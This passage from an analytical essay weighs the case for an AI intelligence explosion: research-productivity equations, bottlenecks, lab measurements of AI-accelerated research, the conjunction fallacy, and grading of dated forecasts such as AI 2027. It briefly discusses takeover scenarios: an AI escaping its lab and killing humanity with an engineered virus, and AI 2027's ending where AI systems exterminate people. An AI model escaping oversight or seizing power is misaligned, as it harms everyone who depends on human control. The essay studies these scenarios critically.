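The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. A positive β means that each advance makes the next one harder, and a λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. With a fixed number of human researchers, *A* grows more slowly than an exponential. But if the researchers are AI systems, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The total exponent on *A*, which corresponds to *p*, is then 1 + λ − β. If λ = 0.75, the exponent is 1.25 when β = 0.5, so the growth rate rises even though ideas are getting harder to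 find, but it is 0.75 when β = 1, so the growth rate falls.

One commenter on Riley Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thorstad's paper made the same reply about the whole economy, citing work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Someone answered that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive, only one reason for doubt that a strong argument would have to overcome. Another participant doubted that rapid economic growth would show that AI could overpower people. Both answers are fair. The equation shows that falling research productivity is compatible with an explosion, but it doesn't show whether λ exceeds β. It also describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, which is not quite what Good meant. Forethought treats the equation as a lower bound, because the machines could work on their intelligence as well as their efficiency.

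Adding AI researchers helps only if they have enough resources to work with. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leave the last tenth alone, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Thorstad argues that a single such bottleneck could stall self-improvement. Chips for experiments are the obvious candidate. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than the final training of its products. If chips have two-thirds of the weight in producing research and researchers have one-third, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips raises output by only 26 per cent. According to an automated summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), that weighting cuts the returns to roughly a third, which puts them below the level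 that an explosion requires.

One of Harris's readers replied that intelligent search finds ways around bottlenecks, and that Thorstad's reasoning would also have ruled out superhuman chess programs. Another said that the inputs to AI can stand in for one another: a laboratory short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to produce more. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that software is only one of several parts of AI development that could form a feedback loop. Researchers could measure how far extra thinking can replace experiments, but attempts to estimate it from past spending have been inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing what they achieve.

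Physical limits are harder to dispute. The transistors on the best chips are about ten atoms across, circuits overheat if they carry too much energy, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Defenders can accept these limits, since a curve may follow the *p* = 1.5 column for a long way before it flattens, but their case depends on how much growth is possible before then. Thorstad suggests that algorithms may already be close to their best possible performance, which looks doubtful for language models. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of about 700. Other parts of the work have much less room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

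Thorstad's remaining technical objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

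Part of this depends on the scale. Every 400 points of lead in Elo multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in that ratio. The exponent *p* also depends on the scale. If intelligence doubles every year on one scale, *p* is 1, but on a scale that counts the doublings, intelligence rises by one unit a year and *p* is 0. But choosing a scale on which growth looks faster does not answer Thorstad, because defenders still have to show that a gain on their scale brings a matching gain in the ability to design AI.

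These objections rest on Thorstad's view that the claim of an explosion is extraordinary and deserves little confidence until someone supports it with extraordinary evidence. One commenter asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would persuade him.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

A partial answer comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, who work out what somebody would have to measure. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep it going without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips. That happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

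return to research × extra research per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms and the resources going into research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points on the index when its training becomes 2.7 times as efficient. There is almost no evidence on how much each point adds to research, so they calculate that it would have to add 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

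Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive. Over a longer period, the company appears to have fallen short. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with Claude, a figure Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points works out at only 9 per cent a point. The engineers would have had to report a gain of more than ninefold to reach 15 per cent.

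The 9 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks because it is an average over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19 per cent, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the number to be rising, and their model allows for a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's nine authors describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

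Most of the other evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders need internal figures. It provides some, including an increase of about eightfold in the lines of code Anthropic's engineers merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. However, lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and someone has to check them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic, which is a small-scale example of Thorstad's bottleneck. METR's survey of technical workers found smaller gains, between 1.4 and 2 times, but those workers were also judging their own productivity.

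In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index. The index rates research work from level 0 (no AI involved) to level 5 (no human involved). At level 4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that 26 per cent of the work had reached level 4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that none had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages.

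The rise is steep, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast the research advances. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect may be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, if supervising Claude takes up the time it saves.

OpenAI's figures raise a similar difficulty because they measure an input to research. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the late jump came when staff got access to a new model.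 Researchers presumably spend that much because they find the agents useful. But if spending rises sharply and the algorithms improve no faster than before, the return to research has fallen and the 15 per cent threshold goes up.

Forecasts of full automation do not settle whether AI progress will accelerate either. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without people. Even then, each successor could be harder to build than the last. METR asked about acceleration more directly in a small study from August 2025. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median skilled forecaster gave 8 per cent.

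The feedback loop is real and probably getting stronger, but no public measurement shows that it can sustain itself. The evidence is enough to make an intelligence explosion a serious possibility, though it doesn't meet Thorstad's standard of extraordinary evidence.

### What the growth claim does for a story

In a singularity story the whole world usually changes, but faster progress inside AI laboratories might not be enough to cause that. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could speed up first in work that machines can easily check, such as software and mathematics, while messier work moves slowly. An AI system might become extremely good at making AI training cheaper without becoming much better at running a hospital. Public opposition can also slow change. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition helped cancel at least twenty American data-centre projects.

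Suppose a novelist writes that an AI begins to redesign itself in March 2029, is a hundred times more capable by the autumn, escapes from its laboratory and wipes out humanity with an engineered virus. Good evidence that *p* is below 1 would undermine the hundredfold jump and probably the rest of the plot. Evidence that *p* is above 1 would make such a jump much more believable, but it wouldn't settle the month, which also depends on *k* and on when the process starts. The same is true of *AI 2027*, a dated scenario whose schedule rests on a growth model of this type. The escape and the virus depend on the AI's goals and on how well people guard it, and the equation includes neither.

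## Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Many readers would find a story in which an AI starts to redesign itself in March 2029 and kills everyone with a virus more realistic than the bare statement that AI might destroy humanity. Each added detail, such as the month or the weapon, makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen as described.

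"Realistic" can mean at least three things. A story is internally consistent if no part of it contradicts another. It is causally possible if each event could cause the next. And it is typical if it unfolds the way such events usually do, including delays and accidents.

A builder's schedule can be realistic in the first two senses but not in the third. Suppose he promises to strip out a kitchen in week one, do the pipes and wiring in week two, plaster in week three and fit the cupboards in week four. Nothing in the plan contradicts anything else, and each job makes the next one possible. But most kitchens take longer, because a pipe turns out to be in the wrong place or the plasterer falls ill. The customer can only know that by knowing about other kitchens. Nobody has seen a singularity, so people can only compare a story about one with loosely similar things, such as large software projects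 or the spread of electricity, and they will disagree about which comparison is fair.

### The conjunction rule

Two events cannot be more probable together than either is alone, since every case in which both happen is also a case in which the first happens. In symbols:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Under the conjunction rule, a story can be unlikely even if each of its steps is likely. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The whole story then has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. With twenty such steps, the probability is about 12 per cent.

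Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people's judgments often break this rule, even those of professional forecasters. They questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which keeps a few high answers from dominating) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events, so adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate.

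Other questions produced smaller effects of the same kind. The forecasters put the chance of a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 per cent, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36 per cent. Among 245 students, those asked about the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people gave 2.2 per cent on average, while those asked about a California earthquake causing such a flood gave 3.1 per cent.

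No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted herself, because each saw only one version of the question. The second group may have learned from the mention of Poland about a route to a break that the first group had not thought of. If so, that oversight made the first group's estimate too low.

That may explain the Poland result, but it cannot explain the experiments in which people saw both statements. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable, yet 58 per cent chose it. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, only 29 per cent of another group made the mistake, so the link between age and heart attacks seems to have caused about half of the errors. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that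 people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and that their high answer to the easier question raises their answer to the harder one.

They also found that a cause or motive tends to have this effect when it explains the outcome well, is fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted. Competent writers of singularity stories look for such details. For example, a machine that kills everyone seems unmotivated until the writer mentions that it wants the planet's surface for solar panels. The reader then judges how likely such a machine would be to clear the surface, and may forget to ask how likely it was to want the panels. In an earlier essay, *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the Poland experiment to criticise predictions of this sort and invited readers to count the details that their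 favourite futurist tacks on.

### Imagining several futures at once

Trying to correct for a vivid story by imagining its rivals just as vividly can make probability judgments worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this with experts on politics and described the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts gave probabilities to alternative futures, imagined in detail how these could come about, and then judged them again. Since only one of the futures could happen, the probabilities should have added up to no more than 100 per cent. According to Steve LeCompte's review of the book, the totals rose significantly above that, and the error was worse for more detailed scenarios. The same thing happened when experts imagined ways past events could have turned out differently.

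The effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. It was also stronger for experts than for "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for well-informed professionals judging a subject outside their own, and stronger for foxes than for hedgehogs. Tetlock took the last two terms from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. A hedgehog explains everything by one big idea, while a fox draws on many and keeps doubting them. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of the study. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) reports that foxes who specialised in the topic did worst of all in these exercises, and that the hedgehogs' habit of scoffing at odd hypotheticals protected them.

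An invented example shows why it isn't enough to scale the numbers back down. Suppose an expert judges three futures for a country, first cold and then after imagining each in detail:

| Future | Before (%) | After (%) | After, scaled to 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major change | 60 | 55 | 39 |
| Gradual reform | 25 | 45 | 32 |
| Upheaval | 15 | 40 | 29 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | 100 |

The last column adds up, but the expert now thinks upheaval is almost twice as likely as before, even though she has learned nothing new about the country. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock's experts had to face their inconsistent totals, foxes tended to move towards estimates like those in the last column, while hedgehogs tended to go back to those in the first.

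These totals must be wrong, because the probabilities of rival outcomes cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. It is less certain how much the exercises reduced accuracy. Caplan writes that they led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen, and concludes that the consultants who sell scenarios as a cure for overconfidence are too confident in their method. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited. Later forecasting tournaments trained people to watch for totals above 100 per cent, so training may correct the error. But a person who reads one gripping story about machines taking over, one about machines creating abundance and one about stagnation should expect to overestimate the probability of each.

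### Multiplying the steps of a singularity

The conjunction rule also offers a way to judge a singularity story piece by piece. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, written shortly before 2011, broke Vinge's version into three events:

- A: within about a hundred years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers set off an intelligence explosion.
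- C: this transforms the world until it is unrecognisable.

In this set-up C cannot happen without B, and B cannot happen without A, so

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B)

Nielsen asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could defend when even leading experts understand so little about intelligence. He did not argue for particular values. He thought that putting event A at 1 per cent would take a deep insight, which nobody yet had, into how human thought works and how it compares with computing, and that a person who put it at 99 per cent would have to be sure no unknown obstacle lay ahead.

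| Probability | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| C (the product) | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

Nielsen called both ends of the wide range extreme and rounded the moderate range to between 1 and 50 per cent. He wrote that even one chance in 500 begins to be a serious possibility. Most people would now raise the first probability. Setting it to 0.9 and leaving the other moderate ranges unchanged gives 5 to 58 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining spread comes from the second and third steps.

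The estimate is a good answer to somebody who dismisses the singularity as absurd, but it is not much help beyond that. One of Nielsen's readers found a flaw in how he chose the ranges. Suppose we add a step between B and C, that the superhuman machines care about the physical world at all and don't withdraw into virtual ones. Nielsen replied that this changes nothing because P(C given B) is the product of the probabilities of the two smaller steps, which is mathematically correct. But somebody who knows little about either step will be tempted to give each of them 0.2 to 0.9 as well, and their product then runs from 0.04 to 0.81. The bottom of Nielsen's wide range falls from one in 500 to one in 2,500 only because somebody described the same event in more steps.

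When someone estimates a story's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, the number of steps can affect the answer more than anything the person knows about them. Someone unsure about the steps might give each one a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which seems modest. But the answer is then at least 10 per cent for a story with one step and at most 35 per cent for a story with ten.

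### Long chains can mislead the other way

Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a middling probability, and multiplying them to get a tiny number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the American statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best an even chance at each. Multiplying six even chances gives 1.6 per cent, which Silver rounded to 2. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

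The main trouble is that the stages were not independent. A candidate who survives four of them is probably more popular than the forecaster had supposed, and so has better odds in the fifth. Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, and a 95 per cent chance that he was a weak one, with a 40 per cent chance of passing each. His chance of passing all six stages is then about 3 per cent, not far from Silver's estimate. But after he has passed four, the probability that he is strong has risen to 57 per cent, and his chance of passing the last two is 53 per cent. A forecaster could have been right to say 3 per cent in August and 53 per cent in March. Yudkowsky grants in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that a low starting figure might not have been crazy. The mistake was to claim that the last two stages would still be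 even bets after he had passed the first four.

The earlier figure of 35 per cent for ten steps is correct if each step has a 90 per cent chance *given* that the earlier ones have happened. If somebody has instead given each step a 90 per cent chance on its own, the chance of all ten could be as high as 90 per cent, when one hidden fact decides them all, or as low as zero, when exactly one of them is bound to fail. According to Arbital, people find it hard to adjust the later probabilities in advance, because imagining that Trump has won four stages changes their minds much less than seeing it happen.

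A chain can also leave out other routes to the same result. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth. One of Nielsen's readers pointed out that his chain omits machines no cleverer than people, which could still transform the world because anyone can copy software quickly and run it faster. If each of Nielsen's three probabilities is 0.5, the chain comes to 12.5 per cent. If human-level machines that never improve themselves also have a 40 per cent chance of transforming the world, that route adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10 per cent, for a total of 22.5 per cent.

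If an outcome can come about by twenty independent routes, each with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. People tend to miss this. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who judge by scenarios rate an outcome that needs a string of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, as likelier than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure.

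But the calculation for routes also depends on independence, so an advocate can push a probability up by listing many routes as easily as a sceptic can push it down by listing many stages. Suppose all twenty routes to ruin require a machine with harmful goals, and the chance of such a machine is 10 per cent. If each route succeeds half the time once the machine exists, its probability is still 5 per cent. But the chance that at least one route happens is about 10 per cent, instead of the 64 per cent it would be if the routes were independent.

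Multiplying by stages is valid, and Yudkowsky goes too far when he calls it "a doomed methodology" and advises people not to use it at all. An outcome that needs several things to happen can't be likelier than the least likely of them. His examples show that people often put bad numbers into the formula, but the conjunction rule still applies to a detailed story, whether or not its steps depend on one another. The story of March 2029 is less probable than ruin by some route or other, however badly people estimate either.

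### The likeliest history and a typical one

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to their own story of ruin. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they write that every detail is an opportunity for the story to be wrong, and call the version they chose "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They expect the real future to be full of strange details that readers would find hard to believe in a story. They suggest that someone who went back to 1925 to explain social media and obesity would have to overturn the listener's picture of the world, since most people then had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator. They set the story close to the present because that was easier to write, and were unsure whether events would begin so soon.

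The two adjectives in the remark are compatible because they mean different things. Yudkowsky and Soares's story is plausible in that a reader can follow how each step leads to the next, and unrealistic in that real history is less tidy. The argument is somewhat risky, because an author could use it to dismiss any criticism by saying that reality is stranger still. They could give a better reply, which is that Sable, the AI in their story, has many options at each point and the story arbitrarily follows one. A critic who finds a particular move far-fetched therefore hasn't shown that the others would fail.

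The same difference affects dates. Max Harms made this point about *AI 2027* soon after it appeared, in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), under the heading "Mode ≠ Median". The mode is the single most likely value, and the median is the value with half the probability on either side. Harms broadly agreed with the scenario and placed its kind of narrative, in which humans lose control around the end of 2027, at the mode. He put the median at about 2030 or 2031. By his account, the writers worked forward step by step, each time imagining the most plausible next event. The result is "unrealistically smooth", because in real life a war starts or a legislature passes an unexpected law. Some surprises speed things up, but he thought they could not do so by as much as others could slow things down.

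The most likely history of a project can be untypical. Suppose a project takes thirty months if nothing goes wrong, and each month has a 10 per cent chance of one serious surprise. The probability of no surprises is 0.9^30, or 4.2 per cent. The probability of a single surprise in a particular month, such as month seven, is only 0.5 per cent, and histories with more surprises in particular months are less likely still. The smooth history is therefore more probable than any other specific history, but there is a 96 per cent chance of at least one surprise. The average number of surprises is three, so if each delays the project by six months, the average delay is a year and a half.

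Harms noted that adding a couple of strange events would bring the scenario closer to the usual level of strangeness, but those particular events would probably not occur. He predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* and find it too fast. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Thoughts on AI 2027* also expected slower progress than the scenario describes, and gave the second half of 2028 as a median date for AGI.

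A writer who always picks the most probable next event may not even end up with the most probable history. Suppose a government is 60 per cent likely to leave AI companies alone and 40 per cent likely to take them over. If it leaves them alone, ten different things could follow with equal probability, so each of those histories has a probability of 6 per cent. If it takes them over, one result has a 90 per cent probability, so that history has a probability of 36 per cent. The writer would choose to have the government leave the companies alone, and would end up with one of the 6 per cent histories.

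### What a detailed story can establish

Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination, establishing that an outcome is feasible, and setting bounds on its probability. The conjunction rule gives a lower bound, because an outcome is at least as probable as any story that ends in it. A reader who gives the story of March 2029 one chance in ten thousand must therefore give human extinction at least that probability. This bound is very low, but it is enough to answer someone who calls the outcome impossible.

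A story shows a possible path only if every step in it could really happen, and prose can easily hide a step that couldn't. "The AI designed a virus," for example, leaves out who made the virus, with what equipment, and how the AI tested it. Adding those details makes the whole story less likely to come true, but it gives a biologist something definite to check.

Readers can also find out which assumptions a story needs by removing its details one at a time. Removing the month doesn't change the ending. Removing the virus doesn't either if the machine could use other weapons, so someone who rejects the story because viruses are hard to design still has to consider those weapons. But if the machine has no goal that conflicts with human survival, nothing else in the plot gives it a reason to kill anyone.

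## Dated singularity stories checked against events

Readers can check a dated story against events, as well as ask whether each step could lead to the next. Good's deadline for an ultraintelligent machine, the end of the twentieth century, passed without one. Vinge gave two deadlines in his 1993 essay. He first wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive "during the next thirty years". Then, after recalling Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, he gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

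The thirty years ran out in 2023, so the first statement was wrong. The second is only half tested, because the event did not happen before 2005 but the upper limit is still four years away. People could also disagree about what would count. One of Vinge's routes was a link between people and computers so intimate that the users become superhuman, and he thought that even in 1993 someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test. But the event he had in mind was a runaway, in which superhuman minds drive progress beyond human control. In November 2026, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported that human researchers still controlled the work at Anthropic, although AI had sped it up a great deal.

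Vinge's forecast hasn't failed, but it has become less likely to come true as the years have passed. Suppose that by "surprised" Vinge meant a 5 per cent chance of arrival before 2005, a 5 per cent chance of arrival after 2030 or never, and an even spread over the 26 years between. The four years from 2027 to 2030 then held 13.8 per cent of the original probability. Since arrival before 2027 is now ruled out, the chance of arrival by 2030 is 13.8/(13.8 + 5), or 73 per cent, and the chance of arrival after 2030 or never has risen from 5 to 27 per cent. This calculation accounts only for the time elapsed, and anyone impressed by recent progress in AI would put the chance of arrival by 2030 higher.

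### A history of 2022 to 2026, written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published "What 2026 looks like" in 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way up to 2026. At several points he could think of nothing better than something that seemed implausible, so he wrote that down. He expected events to diverge quickly from his account, and asked anyone who later held that against him to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had proved more accurate.

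By the conjunction rule, a story with dozens of details will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so a grader has to check each claim separately. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the publication date of Kokotajlo's earlier post could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Alexander was not a neutral judge, since he had just written a new scenario with Kokotajlo, but the broad course of events supports him. Kokotajlo had described a boom in language models more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

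Some of his dates were too late. He put American restrictions on chip exports to China in 2024, and AI matching people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025. Both happened in late 2022.

He seems to have been more fundamentally wrong about propaganda. The story gave a large role to AI systems that persuade and censor, but one of his later co-authors has acknowledged that AI propaganda has not been as effective as people feared. Part of the prediction may be impossible to grade, because measuring how far propaganda moved an electorate would require seeing the same electorate without it.

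People still discuss "What 2026 looks like" because it did well, so it is a biased sample of dated stories. *2025 in AI predictions* includes some predictions that did badly. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. Another forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025, and a programmer offered to bet up to $100,000 that AGI, defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems as well as he could, would exist by the end of that year. The last two didn't happen, and the grader called Musk's claim only "mostly false" because it was vague. Kokotajlo's success shows that a well-informed person could foresee the outline of the next few years of AI, but not that the method works reliably, because nobody remembers the stories that used it and failed.

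The story also stopped before any singularity. Kokotajlo had meant to continue it to extinction or utopia, but OpenAI hired him a year later and limited what he could say in public. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, partly to write the sequel.

### The story, the model and the authors' own odds

The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up AI research. The systems automate programming by early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In the "race" ending they exterminate humanity, and in the "slowdown" ending people keep control. The group wrote the story one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had in 2021, then scrapped the draft and started again.

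The story follows a single path, in which a superhuman coder (an AI far faster and cheaper than the best human programmers) arrives in March 2027. A computer model published with it gave a range of dates for this milestone. Co-author Eli Lifland got a median of December 2028 from the model, but his own median was 2030, to allow for mistakes he could not identify. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there is about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast.

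The group chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. By their own odds, events were always more likely to fall behind the story's schedule than to keep up with it. If the story's events don't happen in 2027, that would therefore be only weak evidence against their probabilities, although it would embarrass anyone who had quoted the story as a prediction.

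The model drew on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the horizon in early 2025 was about 15 minutes. Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years. In one version of the model, the horizon doubled every 4.5 months. In another, which got about as much weight, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

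t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

However large *n* becomes, *t* never reaches 45. The horizon goes to infinity after 45 months wherever it started. A computational physicist who worked through the group's code in 2025 made this a central objection. Another reader set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the full simulation still put the likeliest arrival in mid-2026, with a median of 2035. The formula shows why. Here is how long each version takes to reach ten working years of 2,000 hours:

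| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

In the last column, making the AI of 2025 sixty billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. Its arrival date depends almost entirely on the 4.5 months and the 10 per cent. The physicist complained that the group had used exactly 10 per cent in every run, with no allowance for error, and had given little reason for choosing it.

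The group's reasons for expecting shrinking doubling times were fairly weak. One was that METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with seven months since 2019, but METR acknowledged that this might be a one-off gain from training AI systems to work as agents. The group also argued that companies now released their models sooner after training. This counts against shrinking doubling times, because if companies held older models longer before release, the real gaps between models were longer than the gaps between their release dates, and recent growth was slower than it looked.

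Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He disagreed with much of it but agreed to drop the argument about release dates. His revised model also treated the 10 per cent as uncertain. One can also defend a curve that goes to infinity as an approximation over a short period, and a machine that could handle a task of any length would in a sense have an infinite horizon. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon does. It added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue, and was encouraged that all three gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing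 views.

The physicist seems right about the original model, which could add little support for the date beyond the judgment that went into it. But a bad parameter can also make a forecast too slow. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander on an influential earlier model by Ajeya Cotra. He says she came close on company spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year when the real figure was about 200 per cent.

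### How fast the story is coming true

In early 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable claim a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the story and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 65 per cent, but the individual results varied a lot:

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
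|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | from 72% to 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The average depends on the method. The group first averaged within categories, because seven of its fifteen predictions were about computing power. Averaging the predictions individually gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that events dated August 2025 had essentially all happened by the end of September. Since the story came out in April, that is five months of plot in six months of real time, or 83 per cent. The check's writer admitted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.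 Some of the hits were also not really predictions. The group noted, for example, that its description of how companies write rules for their models' behaviour was already true when the story appeared.

In the story, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027, which is months 21 to 33 after publication. Dividing those months by the pace of 0.65 moves the jump to months 32 to 51, or from December 2027 to about July 2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it pushed the dates back further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

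Later gradings put the pace higher, at "more like 75%" in a July 2026 note and 70 to 90 per cent in the August update. These figures are not strictly comparable with the first one, because in August the group stopped counting old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been especially slow. The group also recorded a clear miss on the story's prediction that by the middle of 2026 the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects and be concentrating its computing power on them. It thought it would probably have heard if this had happened. Its worst quantitative error was about how much the public would care about AI, although it wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey to measure that.

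The authors' forecasts changed more than the gradings did. Their main milestone in early 2026 was an "automated coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026 Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that METR's time horizon was doubling faster than they had assumed. Another was that Kokotajlo was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

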